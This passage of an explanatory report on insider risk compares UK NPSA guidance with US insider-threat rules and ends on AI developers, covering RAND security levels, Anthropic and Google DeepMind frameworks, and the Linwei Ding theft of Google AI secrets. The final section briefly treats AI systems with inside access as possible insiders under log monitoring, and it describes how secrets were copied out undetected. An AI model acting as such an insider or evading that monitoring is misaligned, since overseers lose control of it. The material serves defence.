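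Training on insider threats was optional and not part of induction, although about 78% of staff had taken it. Border Force relied on line managers to know what access and equipment departing staff had. It carried out no role-based risk assessments. Senior leaders saw no value in them and didn't want to single out particular grades. Neal thought the assessments would help Border Force explain why it sometimes had to treat one job differently from another.

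Morale was also poor. Only 42% of Border Force respondents said they were proud to tell people where they worked, compared with 67% across the Civil Service, though just under half of the workforce replied. The inspectors concluded that disaffection and unhappiness about pay had probably raised the insider risk. That is reasonable, but the survey can't show that anyone misused their access as a result. According to Neal, CPNI's 2013 study found that revenge was the primary motive in only 6% of the cases that did significant damage, and money in 47%.

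### What the government did about it

Neal made eight recommendations. The Home Office (2023) replied that September.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Review insider threat within six months, using NPSA's advice, and then review the resulting plan every year | Partly accepted; an existing committee would consider the findings |
| Give that committee a route to a single senior leader in the Home Office | Accepted, and already "fully implemented" |
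| Make insider threat training compulsory and part of induction | Accepted, for the end of 2023 |
| Publish a social media policy tailored to operational staff | Accepted; the Home Office had published one for the whole department |
| Redacted | Redacted |
| Carry out role-based risk assessments in key areas | Partly accepted, for review by the end of 2024 |
| Give Border Force the relevant vetting, security and personnel data | Accepted, where lawful, for the end of 2023 |
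| Review the anti-corruption intelligence unit | Accepted, for March 2024 |

Civil Service World's *Low pay at Border Force creates 'breeding ground' for corruption, watchdog says* reports that six recommendations were accepted in full and two in part, so the secret recommendation was apparently accepted in full.

Some of the acceptances are weaker than they look. The senior leader in the second row was the Director General of Border Force, who, by Neal's account, could not settle matters that involved the rest of the Home Office. The department said, however, that personnel issues could go to its Chief People Officer.

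The Home Office had a better argument against role-based assessments. It wanted to apply the same measures to everybody so that it could move officers around freely, and it thought concentrating on certain teams would complicate personnel policy. If an officer checks passports one week and lorries the next, a rating attached to her grade is of little use. But Border Force could rate the postings instead, and identify those where an officer could wave a lorry through alone.

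Neal's inspection measured Border Force against NPSA's guidance, so it could show where Border Force fell short of the guidance but not whether the guidance was right. He also could not say whether corruption had fallen since 2018, because the data Border Force gave him was too limited to show trends in its intelligence or investigations.

### Do staff report suspicious approaches?

NPSA relies heavily on employees to speak up, and researchers have tested how often they do. In 2020 psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. The three messages, each more blatant than the last, came from a supposed recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. The researchers had adapted them from messages that real adversaries had sent.

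According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, no more than 39% of the 300 employees reported the approach. A later MITRE paper puts the rate at 35%.

Some of the silent employees may have missed the messages or taken them for spam, which is less worrying than seeing the danger and ignoring it. The experiment also took place at only one American company and involved a stranger. Reporting a colleague is probably harder, because the person may be a friend and may find out.

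A 39% reporting rate is more useful when a recruiter approaches several people. If five employees receive the messages and each independently has a 39% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one will do so is about 92%. The company would probably learn about a broad campaign but not about a careful approach to a single engineer.

MITRE has also tested whether training helps. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024), researchers randomly split 72 MITRE staff volunteers into two equal groups. One group read slides about people who use friendly conversation to extract secrets. The other read the same slides, then spent five weeks practising on realistic messages, with feedback. For the next 12 months, the researchers sent both groups test messages, some suspicious and some harmless.

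The group that had practised reported more of the suspicious messages for up to a year. It also reported more of the harmless ones, though MITRE (2024) describes that effect as much smaller. The trial was small, the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject, and MITRE was testing its own training. Even so, the results give employers a reason to prefer practice to slides, and the study shows that researchers can run a proper trial of at least one part of personnel security.

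### What financial regulators have found

British financial regulators have mostly treated insider risk as part of cyber security. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, mentions it in guidance on outsourcing. The PRA's *Data security* tells firms to have robust controls over outsourced data, which may include "ongoing monitoring of 'insider threats'". This covers malicious and accidental misuse by staff at both the firm and its supplier, but it does not create a general duty to run an insider risk programme.

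The regulators also have accredited testers imitate real attackers on the live systems of large financial firms, in a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) recommends simulating malicious insiders because this tests the controls inside a network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge.

Malicious insiders were among the attackers that testers imitated most often in 2025, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025). The regulators counted 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments. Testers exploited staff who had more access than they needed, passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, badly tuned monitoring, and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. Many of these weaknesses would help an outsider as much as an insider.

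The firms had scored their own threat intelligence above target in every area. Those scores may have been fair, since a firm can understand the threats it faces well and still defend itself badly, but they would have been a poor guide to what the testers found.

A simulated attack is better evidence than a questionnaire because it shows directly whether a control stops the tester. But it can test only some of NPSA's advice. It can't show, for example, whether a sympathetic manager would have kept a resentful trader from turning against the bank.

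The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, has collected firms' opinions. Its *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) summarises discussions in a programme of up to 140 firms. Members favoured regular reviews of access, clear responsibility at senior level, exercises based on insider scenarios, and cross-departmental groups to assess possible risks. They complained of too many alerts, privacy rules that differ between countries, and controls that staff saw as punishment. Some had widened their definition of insiders beyond NPSA's to include prospective employees.

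Much of this agrees with NPSA's advice, and it comes from people who do the work. But firms with strong programmes may be wrong to credit consistent support from senior managers, because well-run firms probably have both supportive managers and fewer insider problems. Neither the FCA's summary nor the 2025 CBEST findings added any new regulatory expectations.

### Martin's verdict

In the CREST discussion, Martin said that personnel security has "a pretty thin empirical base". Practitioners rely on many assumptions, including about which warning signs reveal an insider. He said some evidence exists, but much of it is low quality and there are huge gaps. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, likewise describe many approaches as "derived from limited evidence on their effectiveness", and call the discipline immature compared with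 cyber security.

Martin now works with a university laboratory that studies protective security, so he has an interest in calling for more research. But he also ran the organisation that produced much of the advice, so he has little to gain from saying the evidence behind it is thin. He still thinks employers should work out what they want to achieve, try to prevent problems early, and distrust anyone who sells software as a complete solution.

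### Why trials are difficult

Serious insider events are rare, so a trial that counted them would have to be very large. Suppose that one organisation in 20 discovers a serious event each year, and that a good programme would halve that rate. A one-year trial would need about 1,800 organisations, half with the programme and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A three-year trial would still need about 600. These rates are invented, but if events were rarer or the programme less effective, the trial would need more organisations.

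Undetected cases can also make a good programme seem to fail. Imagine a company that has 20 harmful insider events a year but detects only four. It improves its management and monitoring, and the next year it has 12 events and detects six. Harmful events have fallen by 40%, but recorded events have risen by 50%, so a director who saw only the records might cancel the programme.

Organisations also keep quiet about their cases to protect their reputations, their staff and sometimes national secrets. Even Border Force's own insider threat team couldn't see the personnel files, so outside researchers would have had less chance still.

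Comparing organisations that already follow NPSA's advice with those that don't would be easier but could mislead. Some adopt the advice because they are well managed, which would make it look better than it is. Others adopt it because they have just had a scandal, which would make it look worse.

### Acting before the evidence is in

An employer has to cancel a leaver's password without waiting for a trial of 1,800 organisations. The measure costs almost nothing, and a cancelled password clearly no longer works. The same reasoning supports removing unused access and having a second person approve large payments.

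Even a measure with a modest effect can be worth its cost when the possible loss is large. The supermarket whose employee published his colleagues' salaries spent £2.26 million on its response. A control on copying files that costs £10,000 a year would pay for itself even if it cut the annual chance of such a loss by slightly less than half a percentage point, which is too small a change for any trial of a realistic size to detect.

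This argument is much weaker for measures that can do harm, such as intrusive monitoring and clumsy investigations. The seriousness of the threat is not evidence that they help. Without evidence, an employer will also struggle to show that monitoring is necessary, as the law requires. Border Force had similar difficulty making its case for drug testing.

### A study that would settle more

Researchers could learn a lot by measuring things that happen often. They would need only about 300 employees, half trained and half not, to detect a rise from 39% to 55% in the reporting of suspicious approaches. They would need more employees if they assigned whole offices to each group, because colleagues influence one another.

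Big organisations rarely introduce a programme everywhere at once, so a larger study could compare sites that have it with sites still waiting for it. A regulator could recruit, say, 60 sites and draw lots to decide which receive the programme in the first, second and third years. Every site would eventually get it, so the research would not permanently deny protection to any of them.

Assessors who didn't know which group a site was in would check how many of its former employees could still log in, how many of its staff had access they didn't need, and how long it took to notice a simulated insider. They would also count false accusations, grievances and resignations, because a programme that catches simulated insiders but drives out good engineers may not be worth having. All sites would need to use the same definition of an insider event from the start.

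An independent body could keep records of real incidents confidential and publish only the totals. After several years, it could check whether sites that did well on the simpler measures had suffered less harm. NPSA could test its maturity scores the same way, by recording each site's level at the start and then checking whether the "Excellent" sites had fewer serious events than the rest.

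## How does the UK approach differ from the American schemes?

NPSA now defines an insider in almost the same words as the American agency that advises private industry. But in Britain "insider threat" means a person or a group, while in America it usually means the possibility that someone will do harm. The two countries differ more in what they require of organisations. US federal agencies with access to classified information must run an insider threat programme and monitor their classified networks, whereas NPSA can only advise. A company with no classified work gets voluntary advice in either country.

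### Three American definitions

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing the classified documents that Chelsea Manning had leaked. The order set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, which wrote a National Insider Threat Policy and minimum standards for the executive branch. Obama issued both in November 2012. The task force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains all three texts. The policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource".

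This wording is in the present tense, so on a strict reading it leaves out former staff. It also leaves out people who know about a resource but have no access to it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises the companies and local governments that run critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". NPSA's 2023 definition uses the same clause, with "previously had" instead of "had", "the" instead of "an", and minor differences in spelling and punctuation. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, because NPSA had cited recent changes by the US government and Carnegie Mellon's CERT. Both definitions leave it unclear whether the knowledge has to be authorised.

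CISA and the US national policy both list personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems as resources. NPSA's list also includes processes.

CERT's definition is narrower than NPSA's and CISA's. Its main handbook, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), defines an insider as someone who "has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets". NPSA and CISA count a window cleaner with a pass to the car park as an insider, but CERT probably would not.

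Americans had discussed former staff for years before NPSA added them to its definition of an insider. INSA, an alliance of intelligence and security organisations, drafted a definition of insider threat that covered anyone who "has, or once had" access (INSA, 2015). Several industries had complained that the existing definitions made it harder to run their programmes.

The table compares the four sets of definitions as written.

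| | NPSA | US national policy | CISA | CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone with authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources | Anyone with authorised access to a US government resource | As for NPSA | Anyone with authorised access to an organisation's critical assets |
| Former staff | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge without access | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
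| Intent behind an "insider threat" | Intends harm, or is likely to cause it | Witting or unwitting | Malicious, complacent or unintentional | Malicious or unintentional |
| Whose harm counts | The organisation's | The security of the United States | The organisation's, including its staff | The organisation's |
| What "insider threat" names | A person or group | A possibility | A possibility | A possibility |

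The entries in the row on harm differ because the texts have different purposes. The national policy is meant to protect government secrets, so an employee who steals petty cash would hardly count as an insider threat under it. A shop that follows CISA or NPSA can apply the term to an employee who steals from the till.

### A person or a possibility?

CISA defines insider threat as "the potential for an insider to use their authorized access or understanding" of an organisation to harm it. CERT also defines it as a "potential", and the US national policy defines it as the threat that an insider will use their access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm". NPSA uses the term for an insider who intends to cause harm or is likely to do so.

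This could cause trouble in a company that works in both countries. Suppose the head office in Boston asks its Bristol branch to list its main insider threats. The Americans expect entries such as "an engineer could copy the designs", but a Bristol manager who has read NPSA's definitions might send back three names. The head office would then hold personal data and an accusation against each person named, instead of an ordinary planning document. The nearest British equivalent to the American term is "insider risk", although NPSA's term also covers how severe the harm would be.

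CERT has moved in the opposite direction from NPSA in how it defines "insider threat". SANS's *Decoding Insider Threat* quotes CERT's older definition, in which a "malicious insider threat" was a person, specifically a current or former employee, contractor or partner who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access. By 2021 CERT defined the threat as a possibility instead and included accidents. It had also begun to call its recommended programmes "insider risk management" instead of "insider threat" programmes. Two years later NPSA also put risk at the centre of its vocabulary, but it used "insider threat" to mean a person, as CERT no longer did.

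American officials don't always keep to their own definitions, and neither does NPSA. According to the minimum standards, programmes should deter cleared employees "from becoming insider threats", which makes sense only if a threat is a person. CISA describes types of insider threat as types of people, such as the negligent insider, but also includes "flaws in systems" as a type of third-party threat.

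The American definitions all depend on an insider using something, usually access, so they fit theft well but neglect badly. One of CISA's examples of negligence, ignoring messages to install security updates, is a failure to act. NPSA's definition of insider risk covers such cases more clearly because it mentions inaction.

### What federal agencies have to do

The executive order applies to every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists 26 minimum standards in six groups and explains how assessors judge each one.

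Each agency head must name at least one senior official to run the programme. That official writes the agency's policy and reports to the head every year on progress, resources, risks and obstacles. The agency must train all cleared employees to recognise insider threats. They must receive this training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access to classified information, and every year after that.

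The agency head must also order the personnel, security and IT departments to share what they know. The insider threat team should get "regular, timely, and, if possible, electronic access" to records including disciplinary files, payroll files, foreign travel, financial disclosures, lie detector reports and print logs. At Border Force, by contrast, the insider threat team couldn't see personnel records, and training was optional. An American agency that worked this way would break US government rules.

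Agencies must also be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, a separate directive extends this requirement to unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations.

These duties extend well into private industry. The policy's definition of an employee includes contractors, subcontractors, consultants and people on government grants, but excludes the president and vice president. Companies whose staff hold clearances must also run their own insider threat programmes, under industrial security rules that became a federal regulation in 2021. The closest British parallel is that companies sponsoring clearances have continuing duties, which also apply only to firms with government work.

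When a rule binds a contractor, up to three parties share responsibility for carrying it out: the agency that hired the company, the company itself, and one of four bodies that oversee industrial security, such as the Department of Energy. The task force tells agencies to ask basic questions early, including who will monitor the contractor's users and who will combine the information. Without answers, each party could easily assume that another was monitoring the users.

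### How binding are the standards?

The order makes the standards binding on the executive branch, but it gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce them in court. The order also depends on funding from Congress. If an agency can't afford all the standards at once, the 2024 guide lets it choose which to fund first, as long as it assesses the risk and its leaders accept the risk.

Agencies assess their own compliance, and the task force checks it independently. By 2024 the task force had assessed the progress of more than 97 departments and agencies. It wrote that getting all of them to meet the minimum standards was "just the first step", which suggests that some still fell short almost 12 years after Obama issued them. Compliance is also incomplete in Britain, where some water companies neglected their role-based assessments.

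The task force chose not to add more compulsory standards because it thought new standards for everyone would produce a "one-size-fits-some solution". In 2018 it consulted agencies on a maturity framework, from which each agency picks the improvements that suit it. Above the compulsory minimum, American agencies therefore have about as much freedom as British organisations that use NPSA's maturity model.

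Another weakness is that the order and the standards date from 2011 and 2012, when far fewer people worked from home. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *NITTF Policy & Legal* describes the task force as continually monitoring them, but that page is now on an archive site, so it is weak evidence of how closely anyone still reviews them.

### CISA's voluntary advice

CISA has no such powers over the companies it advises. *Insider Threat Mitigation* describes CISA's role as providing information and resources, much as NPSA does. It offers a form for organisations to rate their own programmes, which has the same weakness as NPSA's questionnaire.

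CISA has updated its advice twice in 2026. On 28 January it published a guide to assembling a threat management team from several departments. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) notes that the guide is written for critical infrastructure but is also useful to other organisations. CISA's announcement, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*, covered both revenge and "simple human errors". NPSA's insider risk working group has much the same purpose as the American team.

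The larger update came on 9 September, when CISA revised the main guide it had first issued in 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* lists new case studies and advice on remote work, visitor screening and artificial intelligence. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide also recommends that when people lose their jobs, employers warn the IT and security teams, remove access according to the risk, recover equipment and let nobody who has left enter the building without an escort. Neither outlet reports any change to the definitions.

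NPSA starts its risk assessment with what each job gives access to, though it also wants managers to notice behaviour. In the US, CISA starts with behaviour, describing detection as noticing people whose "observable, concerning behaviors" suggest that they might be a threat, after which a team assesses them. CERT, also in the US, is closer to NPSA. Its first recommendation is to list critical assets and ask who has access to each, and how the organisation grants and removes that access.

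Starting with access is safer because it produces fewer false alarms than judging behaviour. CISA's broad categories add to the false alarms. Its workplace violence category includes offensive jokes, which deserve a response from a manager but are a very weak sign that somebody will attack a colleague.

### Continuous vetting

British clearance holders can go up to ten years between full checks. In the meantime, the system relies on "aftercare", in which clearance holders report changes in their lives, such as a new partner, and managers report concerns.

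The United States also used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years. It has since moved to continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance, and staff follow up the alerts. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by late 2021. The legal basis dates from 2008, when the Director of National Intelligence became responsible for setting standards for what the government then called continuous evaluation.

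The US national policy also lets insider threat teams combine vetting records with records of unusual computer activity. An analyst who sees that someone printed 400 pages at midnight can look up that person's foreign contacts and financial disclosures. In Britain, the vetting file, personnel file and computer logs often belong to different organisations.

Continuous vetting is faster at finding anything that appears in a database. If a British clearance holder commits fraud at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the next scheduled review is five years away on average. Their manager may hear about it much sooner, but only if someone reports it. An automated check could find an arrest for the fraud soon after it entered the records. People also have less reason to hide a debt if they expect the check to find it.

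The contents of the databases are a more serious limitation. Gardner and colleagues count the most common sources of stress in CERT's collection of insider incidents. Dismissal appeared in 375 incidents and resignation in 245, but new financial problems in only 33. Credit records would reveal the financial problems, whereas the employer already knows whom it has dismissed. These counts come from publicly disclosed cases, in which a dismissal is probably easier to see than a private debt, so the true gap may be smaller. But Jaros and colleagues also found few signs of financial pressure among Americans who had taken defence material.

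Database checks cannot detect resentment in either system. A good manager might notice it, which is the best argument for aftercare, but managers vary in how much they notice. The UK could add continuous checks to aftercare, since they would not stop managers from talking to their staff. The only drawbacks would be the financial cost and some loss of privacy.

Like behavioural warning signs, automated checks produce false alarms. If a hypothetical 2% of 100,000 clearance holders triggered an alert each year, staff would have to examine 2,000 cases, most of them probably harmless.

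### How much may an employer watch?

The American standards require every cleared employee to sign an agreement about monitoring on classified and unclassified agency networks and on portable devices. In signing, employees acknowledge that the agency could use what it finds in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. A banner on the screen repeats the warning.

A private employer in Britain could ask its staff to sign the same consent form, but that wouldn't make the monitoring lawful, because employees' consent is rarely valid under UK data protection law. The form would still help the employer meet its duty to tell staff what it collects. British law makes exceptions for national security, so an intelligence agency has more freedom than a private employer.

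Private employers in the US generally have more freedom to monitor employees than those in the UK, though how much varies. Gardner and colleagues describe US privacy law as a "patchwork" of federal and state legislation, agency rules and court decisions. They advise companies that work in several places to design their programmes separately for each legal system.

They also expect difficulty with the European limits on how much personal data an organisation may collect and how it may reuse that data. For example, under the American standards, agencies are to give insider threat teams the payroll files they need to resolve a concern. A British company that holds similar files to pay people can't simply copy them into a security database.

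Gardner and colleagues argue that European privacy law and insider risk programmes have closer aims than they appear to, since both try to prevent the misuse of sensitive information. This is true once a database exists, because both require the company to guard it, but less true of the decision to build one, since a security team may want it as large as possible. Their guide lists the United Kingdom as a member of the European Union, although it had left the year before the guide was published. The UK kept a version of the EU's privacy regulation, so most of the advice still applies, but a British employer should follow the ICO's guidance instead.

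### A former contractor gives a talk

Owen, a contractor, installed the control system at a pumping station and left eight months ago. At a trade conference he shows a diagram of the system he drew from memory. It names the software that engineers use to log in from home. He means no harm, and nobody has attacked the station.

Under NPSA's definitions, Owen is an insider because he once had authorised access and still has the knowledge. His talk is an insider event because it could lead to harm. He is an insider threat if he is likely to cause harm. One careless slide probably doesn't make him one, but a series of them might.

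**CISA** would also call him an insider. By its definition, the insider threat existed as soon as he understood the system well enough to harm the company, long before the conference. CISA would class his talk as negligent if he knew he should keep the details private, and as accidental if he didn't.

Owen is an insider under **CERT's** definition if the control system is a critical asset, which it surely is. But CERT defines an insider threat as the potential for people to use "their access", and Owen no longer has any. CERT almost certainly means to include him, because it covers former staff and unintentional harm. Its records include 42 incidents in which people passed on information by word of mouth, so a leak from memory is not unusual.

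The **national policy** would apply only if the pumping station belonged to the US government, for example on an army base. Even then, on a strict reading Owen isn't an insider, because he has no current access. His slide would also matter only if it harmed US security. If the diagram was classified, he could still be in trouble under other laws.

Compulsory rules would have done little to prevent the talk. As a cleared contractor, Owen would have received training within 30 days and signed a monitoring agreement, but no network monitor can detect a diagram drawn at home from memory. The minimum standards set no duties for when people leave, so NPSA's advice on reminding leavers of their obligations is more useful here. CERT also has recommendations on social media and departures.

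Under all four definitions, the company should ask Owen to take the slide down, find out who has seen it, and check that the login software is secure.

### What each side could borrow

The whistleblower clause is the most useful part of the American order for NPSA to adopt. Programmes under the order must not seek to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The task force also wants officials responsible for protecting whistleblowers to help design each programme. NPSA's definitions have no such exception, so a lawful report can count as an insider event. A British employer could write the exception into its own policy without waiting for NPSA.

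British departments would also benefit from a rule that gives insider threat teams access to the records they need, within data protection law, as Neal recommended for Border Force. The American rule is strong because it requires the head of the agency to order departments to share their records.

NPSA uses one set of terms for everybody, a simplicity Americans could learn from. CISA gives two definitions of insider threat on a single page, one for general use and one for its own department, and a company with classified contracts must also follow the one in the US national policy. The British definition of an insider is also broader than the national policy's, which leaves out people like Owen, and so works better for planning.

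American research is larger and easier to check. CERT has collected more than 3,000 insider incidents since 2001, compared with 120 in CPNI's study, and it publishes counts of the methods people used. Its collection includes only people whom a court convicted or found liable, so it probably contains few careless employees, even though CERT's definition includes them. According to Security Today, CISA's latest guide cites research that put the average annual cost of insider incidents at $17.4 million in 2024, up from $16.2 million the year before, and the average time to contain one at 81 days. Those figures don't show whether compulsory programmes reduce the problem. Nor do the task force's assessments, which, like Neal's inspection, measure only compliance.

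## How well does the UK model fit an AI developer?

NPSA's advice on access, records and departures suits an AI developer well. Its advice is weaker on know-how that researchers carry in their heads, and it can't give a private company the clearances that the most demanding security standards depend on. UK law doesn't appear to oblige developers to follow NPSA's advice. Google already had many of the measures NPSA recommends when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, copied AI secrets for almost a year. The advice is also harder to apply to AI systems with inside access, because much of personnel security is designed for human insiders.

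### What the law requires

No UK statute appears to set security rules for a company just because it trains AI models. The nearest entry on NPSA's list of critical sectors is data centres, which would cover only part of a developer's business.

Ministers can still impose duties on individual companies. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them review the purchase of a stake in an AI company and attach conditions, such as limits on who may see sensitive technology. A government contract can also include security requirements.

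Most of what the government offers AI companies is voluntary. Its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles that run from training staff to disposing of old models. It covers tracking assets and controlling access to them, but has little on hiring, grievances or leavers. Secure Innovation, a campaign that NPSA runs with NCSC, covers more of these topics. It encourages founders to put a board member in charge of security, identify their most valuable assets and look into investors and partners before working with them. That is about right for a start-up of ten people, but a company with thousands of staff and a model that foreign states want needs much more.

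NPSA also has a tool that estimates the cost of losing a critical asset, and two free exercises in which managers rehearse an insider crisis. The cost tool may be awkward for an AI developer to use, because a developer whose model weights leak still has the weights, and the cost depends on what somebody else does with the copy.

The criminal law helps mainly when a foreign state is involved. Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The offence applies only if the person knows, or ought to know, that they lack authorisation, and is acting for a foreign power or intends to benefit one. Model weights and unpublished training methods would very probably count as trade secrets, since they aren't generally known to experts in the field and would lose value if they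 were. Separate offences cover information restricted to protect the UK's safety or interests, and assisting a foreign intelligence service.

An engineer who copies the weights for a private competitor commits none of these offences. English law has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors might be able to charge the engineer with fraud by abuse of position, and the company could sue for breach of confidence.

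### RAND's five security levels

AI companies have taken their main yardstick for security from a 2024 report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. The report argues that a thief who had the weights would hold the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. It describes 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also sets out five security levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker than the last.

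RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scheme's five levels to "insights", the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways to attack them. The table shows which attackers each level should usually stop, with examples of the measures for staff.

| Level | Attackers | Measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
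| 1 | Amateurs | None specific to insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Screening of recruits, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine work | Limits on foreign travel, reports on relationships, compulsory holidays, review of publications |
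| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Cleared staff, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site |

An NPSA adviser would recognise much of the second and third levels. The fourth involves the employer in its staff's private lives. Holidays are compulsory because irregularities often surface when the person who usually does the job is away.

The new report fits what insiders tend to take better than the old one does. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the company limits outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take about 93 days. Copying a page that describes how the company trained the model would take less than a second, and a researcher could also remember what it says.

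That page could be worth a lot. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress cuts the requirement to about 35%, so a competitor that would have spent £90 million on computing could reach the same performance for about £32 million.

RAND's levels, like NPSA's maturity levels, are based on expert judgement, and nobody has published figures showing that companies at level 3 lose fewer secrets than those at level 2. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders and human spies were among the main risks and that dividing information into compartments was the main defence, but they disagreed about whether the strictest measures justified the damage to research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which insights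 deserve which level.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, has since called for a national effort in the US to reach the top level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* presents this effort as a matter of American security. No comparable British programme appears to be public.

### What developers have promised

Two developers with large teams in London have published safety frameworks that mention insiders. Both frameworks are largely voluntary, and both companies use RAND's security levels.

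In May 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, narrowed the range of insiders covered by its security standard at the time, ASL-3. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It still covered "basic" insider risk, but this meant risk from people without even temporary access to the systems that process model weights, so the employees best placed to take the weights were outside its scope. Anthropic was candid about this and may have had some protection against those employees anyway, but the exclusion shows how hard the company thought the problem was.

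Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more ambitious. The version in force since July describes a plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's level 4. It also recommends controls on every employee, including the chief executive, which few personnel security programmes attempt. But the logging plan is a public goal rather than a firm commitment, and Anthropic says it can't promise to meet the industry recommendations alone.

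Google DeepMind, based in London, updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The new version sets a "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, explains that this means RAND's level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It welcomes the higher standard but criticises how much still depends on the company's judgement.

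Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept a lower security level if its security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, one company's weak security could justify the same at the others.

Frameworks like these have influenced laws abroad. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. A London developer that sells its models in those places may therefore have legal security duties to foreign regulators, while British guidance remains optional.

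### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in California as a software engineer in 2019. His job was to help the chips in Google's data centres train AI models efficiently. On 21 May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account, and by 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he pasted their text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

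In June 2022 the head of a young Chinese technology company offered a Google employee a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. The employee later founded his own company in Shanghai and became its chief executive. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. In an internal document, his company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

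A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he had applied to a Chinese government talent scheme and promised to help China build computing power to match the rest of the world, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyer argued the documents were not trade secrets and told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime.

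In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the other seven counts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The US government has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

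Prosecutors might have had even fewer charges available in a British court. The National Security Act's test is somewhat easier to meet than the American one, because it can be enough that a person ought to have known they were acting for a foreign power. But a private start-up is not a foreign power, and without a link to a foreign state, prosecutors in England would have had no equivalent of the seven counts that survived.

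### Where each stage might have caught him

| Stage of the UK model | What happened | Could it have caught him? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating roles by access | A junior engineer could open chip designs and data centre software | It could have limited what he took |
| Checks before hiring | He started copying three years after he joined | Almost certainly not |
| Declarations by staff | He hid two outside roles | Perhaps, though he could have lied |
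| Colleagues | One scanned his pass to make him seem present | Yes, if the colleague had reported the request |
| Monitoring | Google's logs recorded the uploads | Yes, and months earlier |
| Investigation | Google questioned him about newer uploads | Yes, by searching older logs at once |
| Leaving | He resigned on 26 December 2023 | Only in part |

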